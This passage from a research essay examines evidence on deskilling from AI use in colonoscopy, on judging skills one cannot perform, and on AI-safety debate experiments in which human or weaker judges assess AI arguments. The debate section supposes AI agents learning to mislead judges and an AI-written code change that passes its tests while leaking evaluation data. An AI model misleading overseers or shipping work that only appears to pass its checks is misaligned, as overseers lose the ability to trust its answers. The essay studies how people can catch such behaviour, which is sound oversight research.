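This matches the published interval. But only 19 doctors did the 1,443 colonoscopies, and some of them are much better at finding adenomas than others. If the better ones did a smaller share of the colonoscopies in the second period, the overall rate would fall even if nobody had got worse. Doctors' rates may also drift up or down for reasons unrelated to AI, and 19 doctors are too few for those changes to cancel out reliably.

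Budzyń and colleagues addressed the first problem with a model that gives each doctor their own starting rate. After allowing for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been (95% interval 0.53 to 0.89). As they describe it, though, the model assumes that the odds changed by the same factor for every doctor. If the true changes instead varied between doctors with a standard deviation of 8 points, averaging over 19 doctors would add an uncertainty of 8/√19, or about 1.8 points, to the 2.3 points above. The combined standard error would be about 2.9 points, widening the interval to roughly 0.3 to 11.8.

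The doctors seem to have changed by different amounts. Among the 14 men, the detection rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could easily be chance. Among the five women, it fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. If the women had kept their earlier rate, the overall fall would have been about two points instead of six. The centres also differed.

| Centre | Before AI | After AI arrived, without using it | Change in points |
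|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 of 197 (29.4%) | 33 of 157 (21.0%) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 43 of 198 (21.7%) | 23 of 110 (20.9%) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 79 of 199 (39.7%) | 53 of 192 (27.6%) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 46 of 201 (22.9%) | 36 of 189 (19.0%) | −3.8 |

Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that rates at the other two were already lower and so could not fall as far, but they accept that the pattern could be regression to the mean. A centre that has had an unusually good three months will probably do worse in the next three, whether or not it uses AI.

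### Different patients, or hurried doctors

The patients also changed. In the second period, 45.4% were men, up from 38.0%, and more patients were sedated. Budzyń and colleagues argue that both changes should have raised the detection rate. They are right about men, but sedation made no clear difference in their own data. The patients were also slightly younger, which would tend to lower the rate, since the doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones.

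Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. But the model used only two age groups, under 60 and everyone else, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown in more than a third of cases. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks some difference between the two groups of patients probably remains. Zhou also points out that it is unclear whether the trial's random allocation covered all the patients in the second group.

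One reason to suspect that the patients differed is that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres used the free appointments to see people on their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the data, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that tired or rushed doctors could explain the drop. But the workload may have grown less than the number of colonoscopies in the data, because the study counted only diagnostic ones, and some of the extra ones presumably replaced screening. Budzyń and colleagues list the suspension among their study's limitations.

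The study also had no data on withdrawal time, which is how long the doctor spends inspecting the bowel on the way out. A shorter time would have suggested that the doctors were hurrying, but not why. They might have been trying to get through the waiting list, or they might have got used to having software look at the screen with them.

The colonoscopies that did use AI make the result harder to interpret. In those, the same doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% without AI a few months earlier. Yet in a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials, AI raised the detection rate by about eight percentage points. Both of the later rates could be low because the second period's patients had fewer adenomas, or because the doctors had got worse and AI made up for only part of the loss. Budzyń and colleagues favour the second explanation. They add that the trials may have exaggerated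 the benefit of AI, because the doctors working without it in those trials had also been using it on other patients. This is possible, but their data don't rule out the first explanation.

Margondai and colleagues repeat another, weak objection, that the study's other measures did not clearly decline, as they should have if the doctors had lost skill. The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or about 20%, nearly the same proportion as the detection rate. The fall was not statistically significant because a few patients have many adenomas, which makes the average noisy. Advanced adenomas, the kind more likely to become cancer, stayed level at about 0.06 per colonoscopy. But at that rate the doctors found only about 50 before and 40 after, too few for the study to reliably detect a drop of a fifth.

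### Lost skill or changed habits

Osmani doubts that a doctor with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suspects that the doctors had just changed their habits. The study's figures support this. In the second period, 648 of the 1,382 colonoscopies were done without AI, so the doctors were still practising finding polyps on their own in nearly half of their procedures. That makes disuse an unlikely cause of any real decline in their ability.

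Budzyń and colleagues put "deskilling" in their title, but the mechanism they propose is closer to Osmani's. They suppose that doctors who are used to AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. Budzyń and Romańczyk also told GI & Hepatology News that the size of the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior". In an eye-tracking experiment they cite, doctors' eyes travelled less far across the screen when AI was marking polyps. In a letter the journal published in response, Levartovsky and Kopylov describe such doctors as "looking for AI markings and not for polyps". A doctor who got into that habit while using AI might well keep it when working without AI.

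In another letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a kinder interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. When software reliably spots polyps, doctors may put less effort into scanning each image and more into exposing hidden parts of the bowel and deciding what to do about what they find. They see no harm in this as long as hospitals keep up doctors' unaided skills, for example by scheduling work with the AI off, and measure performance with and without AI separately. If the Polish doctors did shift their attention this way, it didn't show in how often they found adenomas, even with the AI on.

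In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and their colleague Yuichi Mori say that they meant the study to generate hypotheses, and that the field now needs trials to find out "whether this effect is genuine".

### Three years without a decline in Japan

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at one Japanese centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre had AI in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. The researchers matched patients examined with AI to similar patients examined without it, which left 2,356 in each group.

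They tracked the doctors' results with cumulative-sum analysis, which keeps a running total of how far performance is above or below an expected rate. In a simple version with an expected rate of 25%, each colonoscopy that finds an adenoma adds 0.75 to the total and each one that doesn't subtracts 0.25. A doctor who finds adenomas in 25 of 100 patients ends at zero, while one who finds them in 19 ends at −6. When the total is plotted, a change in the line's slope shows when performance changed, which a single before-and-after comparison can't show.

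Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors whose detection rates had been at least 25% before AI was introduced seemed to get better at working without it, and those with lower rates showed no significant change. Regression to the mean would have lowered the higher group's rates, so it can't explain their improvement.

Three years is long enough for a loss of skill to appear, but also for doctors to improve for other reasons, which could hide the loss. All the doctors used AI, so there was no comparison group to show how much they would have improved without it. The matching doesn't solve this problem, because it made patients seen with AI resemble those seen without it, whereas deskilling would appear as a difference between earlier and later patients seen without AI. The journal's editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, is otherwise enthusiastic but notes that the study left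 out beginners and that some of its authors had developed the AI system.

The matching may not have worked well either. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noted that doctors had found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it, in groups of equal size, and suggested that AI distracts them with trivial polyps. The Japanese researchers answered in their *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that these cancers averaged about two centimetres across, too large for AI to make much difference, and that the two groups had probably differed in some way that nobody measured. This is a reasonable defence of the software, but it weakens the study. If the patients in the rooms without AI were more likely to have cancer, they may also have had more adenomas, which would have helped to keep the unaided detection rate up.

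### Taking the AI away in Norway

A Norwegian team used a different design in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). Thirteen doctors performed a total of 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The team measured how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory to confirm the polyp's type.

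| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI. After it was switched off, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its rate before AI. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the earlier odds, with a 95% interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The low end of that interval corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so the study suggests that a drop as large as the Polish one is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible.

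The AI did not help the experienced doctors find more polyps while they had it. They may have largely ignored it, in which case losing it would have had little effect on them. Results also varied widely between doctors. One experienced doctor's detection rate fell from 36.1% to 28.5%, while another's rose from 14.3% to 27.7%, although the 27.7% is based on only 47 patients.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish and Norwegian results could both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss may have worn off. An average over the whole final phase would also hide a dip that lasted only a few weeks. But continued AI use can't explain the difference between Poland and Japan, because the Japanese doctors also kept using AI in some rooms throughout. That difference may be due to the patients, the doctors or chance.

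Together, the three studies suggest that a few months of using AI is unlikely to cause a lasting loss of skill. The drop in the Polish study may still reflect a real change in how doctors search for polyps when they are used to having help, but the only evidence for this is that one study, and the drop has several other plausible explanations.

### From finding polyps to judging the AI's marks

A doctor who searches the bowel without AI is producing a diagnosis rather than checking one. When the AI is on, the doctor has to check its work, which means noticing polyps it hasn't marked and deciding whether each thing it has marked is really a polyp.

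A doctor who had become worse at searching without AI would also be worse at noticing polyps that the software fails to mark, even without the automation bias seen in mammography, because both tasks take the same search. Judging a mark doesn't require that search, since the software has already done it. The Polish study would be evidence that doctors also become worse at judging marks only if they missed adenomas in plain view because they no longer recognised them. If they missed them because they pulled the camera out faster or moved their eyes less, they could be as good as ever at judging a polyp that somebody points out. Similarly, the engineer might still recognise a bug that an AI reviewer has flagged but overlook an unflagged one.

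The detection rate doesn't show which of these happened. We can't calculate a hit rate from it because nobody knows how many of the patients had adenomas, and the study doesn't report how often doctors mistook harmless tissue for a polyp. The doctors may only have become more willing to dismiss doubtful spots.

Doctors get plenty of practice at judging the software's marks. In *When AI Meets Expertise*, Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) cite studies with 26 or 27 false alerts per colonoscopy, most of them brief. They interviewed 13 Canadian doctors and found that early-career doctors often responded to every alert, while mid-career doctors had learned to ignore the false ones. Most of the late-career doctors had stopped using the software because the alerts distracted them. Interviews can't show whether the mid-career doctors were ignoring the right alerts. Researchers could test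 this by showing doctors short recordings in which the software has marked either an adenoma or harmless tissue, once before they start using AI and again after several months, and comparing how well they tell the two apart (d′).

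## Judging a skill without being able to perform it

All the doctors in the colonoscopy studies had learned to find polyps unaided, so those studies can't show how well people judge a skill they never had. Sport is a better place to look because a basketball journalist may have seen tens of thousands of free throws and still be a poor shot. Researchers can give journalists and players the same test.

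### Predicting free throws

In *Action anticipation and motor resonance in elite basketball players* (2008), Aglioti, Cesari and colleagues showed viewers film of 12 free throws by one professional, half of which went in. They stopped each film at ten different points. The shortest clip ended at 0.43 seconds, before the ball left the player's hand at 0.78 seconds, and the longest showed the ball almost at the basket. After each clip, viewers answered "in", "out" or "I don't know".

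Ten of the viewers played basketball in the Italian professional league, and ten were students who had never played. The other ten were five coaches and five sports journalists who no longer played but watched about eight hours of basketball a week. The last column of the table leaves out the "don't know" answers.

| | Correct | Wrong | Don't know | Correct when they gave an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
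| Players | 66.7% | 3.8% | 29.5% | 95% |
| Coaches and journalists | 43.8% | 16.9% | 39.3% | 72% |
| Students | 40.4% | 10.2% | 49.4% | 80% |

Years of watching seem to have made the coaches and journalists readier to answer without making them much more accurate. The students look better in the last column than they should, because they mostly waited until they could see the ball in flight, and the difference in wrong answers between them and the coaches and journalists just missed statistical significance. Still, the result fits the worry that an engineer who finds code familiar will feel no doubt about it, without being much better at checking it.

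The players' lead over the others was largest while the ball was still in the shooter's hands. In the longest clip, their lead over the coaches and journalists was no longer significant, because anyone can see when a ball is about to go in.

That experiment was small, with ten people per group and one shooter, and a larger one found something different. Li and Feng (2020), in *The effects of sport expertise and shot results*, tested 88 men and found that college and recreational players predicted free throws better than non-athletes only once the ball was falling. Predicting a shot from the shooter's body may take a professional's practice, or the earlier result may have been partly luck. Li and Feng didn't test expert watchers, so their experiment doesn't show whether watching can replace playing.

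The usual explanation for the players' advantage is that people understand a movement partly by rehearsing it in their own motor system. In a second experiment, Aglioti and colleagues stimulated viewers' motor cortex with magnetic pulses and measured how strongly two muscles responded. When clips ended just as the ball left the hand, a muscle of the little finger responded more to misses than to successful shots, but only in the players. The angle of the little finger was the only measured difference between the two kinds of shot at that moment. The effect appeared in only one of the two muscles and at one of the three clip lengths, so the result needs repeating.

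An experiment by Casile and Giese gives stronger evidence of cause. They taught people to walk with an unnatural arm swing while blindfolded, and those people became better at recognising the movement by sight. Since they had not seen the movement while learning it, doing it must have helped. According to *Embodied Cognition With and Without Mental Representations*, the people who learned the walk best also recognised it best.

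### Judges who can't do the move

Predicting a shot differs slightly from judging one. Gymnastics judges score finished performances, and only some of them can perform the skill they're scoring. Alexandra Pizzera, a sports psychologist in Cologne, had 58 judges score videos of 31 gymnasts performing one skill on the balance beam. She compared their scores with a reference score based on detailed video analysis and on expert judges who could use replays and slow motion.

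Pizzera (2015) reports in *The role of embodied cognition in sports officiating* that gymnastics judges who could perform the skill themselves came closer to the reference. Whether they could perform it accounted for 26% of the variation in their accuracy, a correlation of about 0.5. Adding their general gymnastics experience, or their experience of watching or judging the sport, did not improve the prediction. If code review works similarly, having written a lot of code would help an engineer less than having written the kind of code under review.

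The judges reported in a questionnaire whether they could do the skill, and nobody assigned them to learn it, so those who could may also have been more talented or more attentive. A second experiment, *Gaze behavior of gymnastics judges* (Pizzera, Möller and Plessner, 2018), tested 35 judges on the vault and did not find the same advantage. Judges with a higher licence were more accurate, but those who could perform the vault themselves were not, although they looked at the gymnasts in much the same way as the highly licensed judges, with more attention to the feet.

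That similarity matters for explaining the first result. *Embodied Cognition With and Without Mental Representations* proposes that practising a skill teaches people which parts of a performance to look at, and that we need not suppose judges also consult a memory of how it felt. If so, a judge could also learn where to look by judging often or having someone point it out. This is compatible with *Judging Performance in Gymnastics* (Heinen, Vinken and Velentzas, 2012), which compared judges who had only watched gymnastics with laypeople who had done it and concluded that either kind of experience can help.

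Watching a sport as a spectator seems to teach people less about spotting infractions than judging it does. In an experiment that Pizzera describes, Renden and colleagues asked people to tell fouls from dives in football clips. Referees and skilled players did best. Football fans who used wheelchairs, and who had watched a lot of football but played little or none, did no better than novices. In a pole-vaulting experiment, judges and vaulters were about equally good at spotting illegal contact with the bar, and spectators were worse. Some of the judges had been vaulters, though, so their accuracy may not have come from judging.

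Some results from Pizzera's survey of 370 German officials suggest the opposite. Among football referees, time spent watching football as a spectator predicted performance better than time spent refereeing. But the survey measured performance by written exams and observers' evaluations, which are less objective than a test with known answers.

The most direct way to test whether performing a skill helps people judge it is to have them practise it. Pizzera and Raab had one group of footballers practise faking fouls for six weeks while a second group watched and a third did neither. The groups did not differ immediately afterwards, but those who had practised were more accurate in a later test. The experiment is weak evidence either way. In a review, Pizzera describes the result as a long-term benefit, but in the conclusion lists the same experiment as a case where physical practice did not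 improve perception.

*Exploring the influence of judging experience on individual differences* tested whether judging experience improves accuracy among people who can perform equally well. Three qualified figure-skating judges and three skaters who had passed the same skating test scored 30 double Axels. The judges missed the official scores by 1.06 points on average and the skaters by 0.91. Six people are too few to draw a conclusion from that difference, but it gives no sign that the judges' training had made them more accurate.

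### Crowds rating surgeons

In the sports studies, people who can perform the skill mostly judge it better than people who can't. But studies of surgery seem to show that people with no medical training can rate surgeons about as well as other surgeons can.

For *Crowd-Sourced Assessment of Technical Skills*, Holst, Kowalewski and colleagues recorded 12 surgeons, from novices to faculty, using a robot to close a pig's bladder. Seven experienced robotic surgeons rated all the videos, and about 40 members of the public rated each one. The researchers recruited the public raters online for 75 cents a rating and kept only those who paid attention and could pick the better of two sample performances. Everyone used the same form, which scores depth perception, efficiency, control of the robot, gentleness and use of both hands from one to five each, for a total of 5 to 25.

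The crowd's average scores correlated at 0.95 with the surgeons'. The crowd finished in under five hours and the surgeons in 14 days. Holst and colleagues acknowledge that the performers differed so widely in skill that the differences may have been easy to see. Among the eight best-rated videos, the correlation works out at about 0.8, which is still respectable, but eight videos is a very small sample. Three of the researchers later held shares in a company that sells such ratings.

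A correlation shows whether two groups put the videos in the same order, but not whether one group scored more generously. The crowd scored all 12 videos higher than the surgeons did, by 3.7 points on average. The gap was widest for the worst performance, which the surgeons scored at 9.0 and the crowd at 15.5. With a pass mark of 15, the middle of the scale, the surgeons would have failed four of the 12 performers and the crowd none.

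A hospital could correct for this by having surgeons rate some of the videos and adjusting the crowd's scores to match, but it would still need surgeons. The crowd also performed well only when its scores were averaged. Individual members typically differed from the crowd's average for the same video by about four points. Individual surgeons were not much more consistent, differing from the surgeons' average by a little over three.

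Later studies mostly agree with Holst and colleagues. The review *Crowdsourced assessment of surgical skills* (2022) covered 32 studies. Most found a moderate to very strong correlation between crowds' ratings and surgeons', while six found a questionable correlation or none. *Crowdsourced assessment of ureteroscopy with laser lithotripsy video feed* was less encouraging. The crowd watched trainees break up kidney stones, and its ratings did not track the trainees' experience. Experience isn't the same as skill, but the ability to rate one operation may not carry over to another.

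The surgeons' ratings are also an imperfect standard. In *Laypersons versus experienced surgeons in assessing simulated robot-assisted radical prostatectomy*, the two surgeons agreed only moderately, and one tended to score several points lower than the other. If experts disagree about how good a performance must be to pass, a crowd can't be expected to identify the right threshold.

So far the crowd had judged dexterity, but a dexterous surgeon can still do something dangerous. In *Evaluation of crowd-sourced assessment of the critical view of safety*, Deal, Stefanidis and colleagues (2017) had a crowd rate how well surgeons took a specific precaution in gallbladder operations. Before cutting anything, the surgeon should clear away enough tissue to be sure which structures are which. The crowd watched a tutorial on what this looks like, then rated 40 short videos that ended when the surgeon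 cut or clipped something. Their ratings correlated at 0.89 with those of five experts.

Both the crowd and the experts rated 16 of the surgeons as highly skilled, but only two of the 16 had taken the precaution properly. Somebody who judged these operations by how smoothly the surgeon worked would have approved the other 14. Laypeople could see the problem once surgeons had provided a tutorial and criteria. An untrained crowd can apply a list of known dangers, but it is much less likely to add a new one.

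### Students and a rigged calculator

A calculator's answers are easier to check than an operation, and most people could have worked out many of them unaided. LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019), in *When calculators lie*, gave university students arithmetic problems and an on-screen calculator that displayed some wrong answers. They counted a student as noticing an error if the student entered the right answer anyway or retyped the calculation.

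The calculator added 15% to two answers in the first experiment and 120% in the second. The third experiment repeated the second but offered high scorers a chance at a $5 gift card. The table shows the share of calculator users who noticed the errors.

| Problem | Right answer | 15% too high | 120% too high | 120% too high, with a prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,994 − 1,942 | 52 | 21% | 61% | 55% |
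| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | 7% | 15% | 30% |

In the first experiment, only four of the 120 students with a rigged calculator said afterwards that they had been suspicious. The later experiments also included errors that broke a basic rule. When the calculator gave −9 × −7 as a negative number, 58% of users noticed in the second experiment and 39% in the third.

Students whose calculator worked properly retyped the subtraction less than 2% of the time. Treating that as the false-alarm rate gives a d′ of roughly 1.3 for the subtraction with the smaller error. So the students had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but they needed strong evidence of an error before they objected.

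In all three experiments, students who scored better on a separate 28-question maths test were more likely to notice errors. Each extra correct answer raised the odds by between 13% and 27%. This resembles the class experiment suggested for proofs, and the students who were better at producing answers were also better at checking them. But almost any university student can work out 1,994 − 1,942, so most of those who missed that error presumably could have produced the answer and didn't try. LaCour and colleagues think that people who are comfortable with numbers notice a wrong one without deliberately checking. This alertness might well fade in someone who stops doing calculations, but the experiments did not test that.

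Wording the problems as stories also raised the odds of noticing an error about eightfold. In the second experiment, half the students saw bare sums, and the others saw the same sums in stories where the subtraction gave a grandmother's age. Students who saw bare sums did not notice the 120% errors significantly more often than the 15% errors. Someone who can't subtract can still tell that 114 is an unlikely age for a grandmother. Similarly, the fisheries officer might distrust a catch without solving the equations.

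The prize seems to have made students try harder, since they scored higher on the maths test than students in the earlier experiments, but they were no more likely to notice the wrong answers. The programmers told to look for security flaws found many more of them. Telling people what kind of mistake to expect seems to help more than giving them a reason to do well.

### Confidence in checking AI's answers

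In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university campus about how well they thought they could check AI's answers. They ran the survey three times over about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. Each survey included four maths problems of increasing difficulty. Participants who used ChatGPT on a problem said whether they thought its solution was correct and whether they could prove it.

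The share of correct answers fell from 95% on the easiest problem to 48% on the hardest. On the hardest problem, people's belief that the solution was correct was 35 percentage points higher than the share of correct answers, and fewer people thought they could prove the solution than thought it was right. Hümmer and colleagues conclude that the difficult part of working with AI is shifting from finding solutions to verifying them.

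The evidence for that is thin. The figures on checking are entirely self-reported, and nobody tested whether participants could find a mistake. Only people who had used ChatGPT rated its solution, while the accuracy figures come from the answers participants submitted, so the 35-point gap may compare different groups. The participants were volunteers, some joined or left between surveys, and there was no comparison group. Hümmer and colleagues suggest giving people deliberately faulty AI solutions to check, which would be a much better test. For now, the study is evidence that some frequent AI users place too much trust in AI answers to hard problems, but it doesn't show that using AI made them worse at checking.

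### Why the results disagree

One possible explanation is that people can judge an outcome without being able to produce it, but need to have done the work to judge the technique. The free-throw experiment fits this explanation well, because the players' advantage came from reading the shooter's body and faded once the ball's path made the result clear. The grandmother's age is also consistent with it.

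But the balance beam and the bladder closure were both tests of technique, and laypeople seemed to judge the second much better. Some of that difference comes from how the researchers measured accuracy. Pizzera measured how far each judge was from the reference score, while Holst and colleagues measured whether the average rating of about 40 people put the surgeons in the right order. The crowd was too generous to every surgeon, so it would have looked considerably worse by Pizzera's measure. An engineer who has to decide whether a change is safe to use is applying a pass mark, so knowing that the change is better than last week's helps little.

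The beam judges also had a harder task. They had to score small differences in a single quick movement, whereas the surgical videos lasted between 2 and 11 minutes and showed performers ranging from novices to faculty. Pizzera's reference score relied on slow motion and replays. A useful follow-up would test whether judges who can't perform the skill score as accurately as those who can when given the same aids, because reviewers of AI-written code can usually take as long as they like.

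None of these studies asked people to judge reasoning, as lay judges in debate experiments must. A proof or a plan has no visible movements to judge it by, and its result may not be known for years. In the closest case, the gallbladder precaution, laypeople judged whether a surgeon had done enough to justify the next step. They did this well, but only after surgeons had told them what counted as enough.

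### Players who became coaches

Some sports bodies assume that judges need to have competed themselves. According to Pizzera, Germany requires prospective dressage judges to have won medals at a certain level in the same discipline, and France has a similar rule for judo. A medal shows that someone was once able to perform, and it still counts however long ago they stopped.

The only identifiable group of people who had stopped is the five coaches in the free-throw experiment, who had all given up playing basketball, on average 9.4 years earlier. Aglioti and colleagues combined the coaches' results with those of the five journalists, for an overall score of 44%. If the coaches had matched the current players' 67%, the journalists would have averaged 21%, about half the students' score, which seems unlikely. If the journalists did about as well as the students, the coaches scored about 47%.

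The coaches were therefore probably much worse than current professionals at predicting free throws, even though they had played basketball and still watched it every week. That would fit the idea that the ability depends on recent practice. But the coaches may never have played as well as the professionals, and the combined group was about nine years older than the players on average. There were also only five coaches, and their separate scores are unknown, so the result can't establish whether recent practice matters.

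Gymnastics could provide a better test because gymnasts often retire young and some become judges. A national federation should therefore have many judges who could once do a given skill and stopped at different times. Researchers could repeat the balance-beam experiment and also ask each judge when they last performed the skill. This would show whether judges who stopped ten years ago are still as accurate as those who performed it last month.

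## Debate experiments with judges who do not know the answer

Someone overseeing an advanced AI system may have to judge an answer on a subject they know little about, backed by reasoning too long to follow. Debate is a method for helping them do this. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two AI agents take turns making short statements about a question, up to a fixed limit. A person who knows less than the agents then decides which one gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, and training on the verdicts makes both better at winning.

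Suppose two agents debate the AI-written change to the data loader that passed its tests but let evaluation examples into the training data. The first says the change is safe, and the second points out the leak. When the first denies it, the second names one example and the two files that contain it. The engineer can then check for the leak by opening those two files, without having to understand the whole loader.

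In theory, this works even for arguments far too long to read. If every claim rests on ten smaller ones, an argument with a million basic claims at the bottom is six levels deep. At each level the opponent picks the claim it thinks is false, so after six rounds the judge has one basic claim to check. Irving and colleagues show that, with perfect play, debate lets a judge limited to fast checks answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that can be solved with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Without debate, the same judge can answer only questions in NP, which most computer scientists believe is a smaller class.

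In the first experiment in "AI safety via debate", the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% of the time when two agents arguing for different digits chose them. The agents couldn't lie about the pixels they revealed.

When agents can lie, debate relies on the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to keep a whole story consistent, so an opponent can refute it by finding a single flaw. The assumption must also hold for false objections, since an agent can win by attacking a true answer. If the assumption is wrong, training will make the agents better at misleading the judge.

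Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. A judge who always believes the consultant therefore gets half the questions right. Consultancy is a weak baseline, because developers don't normally tell an AI assistant to defend a wrong answer.

### Stories the judge has not read

The first experiments with people, run by Alicia Parrish and colleagues in 2022, used one-turn and two-turn debates about hard reading-comprehension questions. The debates did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy.

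In a design that worked better, the debaters had read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge had not read, according to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. The debaters could show the judge certified quotations from the story. With this design, Julian Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, at least when the debaters were people. Many of the judges' mistakes in consultancy came from the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026). In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues got similar results with language models as the debaters. Debate became more useful with stronger models, but consultancy became more harmful because judges agreed more often with a stronger consultant, whether or not it was right.

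A judge who hasn't read a story lacks only access to it, since most people could read it in about half an hour and then answer the questions themselves. These experiments show that an opponent who has the text will point the judge to the right passage. The engineer, by contrast, can see all of the code but has trouble understanding it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate's advantage shrinks when judges can see the passage, which suggests that some of that advantage came from finding evidence.

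In 2024 Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used weaker AI models as judges and added problems in mathematics, coding and logic that the judge could read in full. On these problems, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer alone.

### Judges who start from a wrong belief

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate can correct a judge who is already mistaken. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, they collected 507 judgments from people recruited online, on ten subjects such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Each person first chose between two general statements, for example that people have built supersonic aircraft or that nobody has built a reliable one. By design, about half the judges held the wrong general belief.

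They then chose between two specific statements, read a debate about them and chose again. The true statement about supersonic aircraft was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false one was that the government had funded some research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. Both debaters were Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words each. One pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976, and the other replied that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist.

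| | People | Correct before | Correct after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |

The improvement with debate is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.028 after correcting for the number of tests). Most of it came from people who held the wrong general belief, whose accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%. Accuracy among the others rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. If the debate had only confused people into guessing, this second group's accuracy would have fallen towards 50%.

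Debate undid much of the harm from a wrong belief, but 57.6% is still a low score when there are only two options. With 92 people, the 95% interval runs from roughly 48% to 68%, so the experiment doesn't clearly show that judges did better after a debate than they would have by guessing. Their d′ was about 0.27, using the standard conversion for a choice between two options, d′ = √2 × z(share correct).

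Consultancy changed more minds than debate did, but about as often toward the wrong answer as toward the right one, so it did not make people more accurate. It still raised their average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, while debate raised it from 58 to 68. The groups' final accuracy scores differ by only nine points, which could be chance with groups this small. The difference in improvement is clearer, but the debate group started ten points lower and so had more room to improve.

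Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit carried over to related questions, but their experiment gives no good evidence that it did. Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different one on the same subject, and 58.4% of them were right (interval 49% to 67%). The p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from 50% if everyone were guessing. For this result alone it would be about 0.14, but the reported value is 1.0. Researchers who run many tests adjust each p-value upwards, because some results will look impressive by luck. An adjusted value can't go above 1, and a value of 1.0 doesn't prove that nothing carried over.

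They argue for a transfer because 58.4% is close to the main debate group's 57.6%. But that difference is uncertain by about 14 points either way, and 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing. The main debate group had scored 50.6% before the debate, but on different questions, which may have been harder.

The best human result, 65.3%, came from weighted voting, in which more confident judges count for more. The researchers simulated the votes by sorting existing judgments into 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate and working out what each group would have decided. The same method gives 45.8% for their judgments before the debate. Three judges voting should do somewhat better than one. If three people are each right 60% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 64.8% of the time. Groups in which most people had started with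 the wrong general belief scored only 44.4%, compared with 86.1% for the other groups. Discussion after the debate didn't help. People scored 63% before talking the question over for up to ten minutes and 62% afterward.

Most of the AI judges gained less from debate than people did. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72% to 48%. The larger models already knew most of the facts, so they had little to learn from a debate. In other runs, the researchers told some of the AI judges to hold a wrong general belief. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 4% to 20%, but GPT-5.2's fell from 17% to 6% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 13% to 8%. An AI judge following that instruction may not behave like a person who is really mistaken, so these runs are weak evidence about how debate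 affects either AI judges or mistaken people.

The researchers wrote the statements themselves and had no experts check them. At least one is debatable, since they count as true the statement that 3D printing has "enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs". They also told the judges not to look anything up, although a few minutes with a search engine would have settled many of the questions. These judges mostly lacked information, much like the judges who had not read the story.

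People with firmer opinions seem to benefit from debate as well. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about the disease. The debaters cited sources, and the judges could question them. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancy sessions. Sceptics ended at 69.0% with debate and 64.3% with consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance. The same 68 people judged all these sessions, so the results are weaker evidence than the number of sessions suggests.

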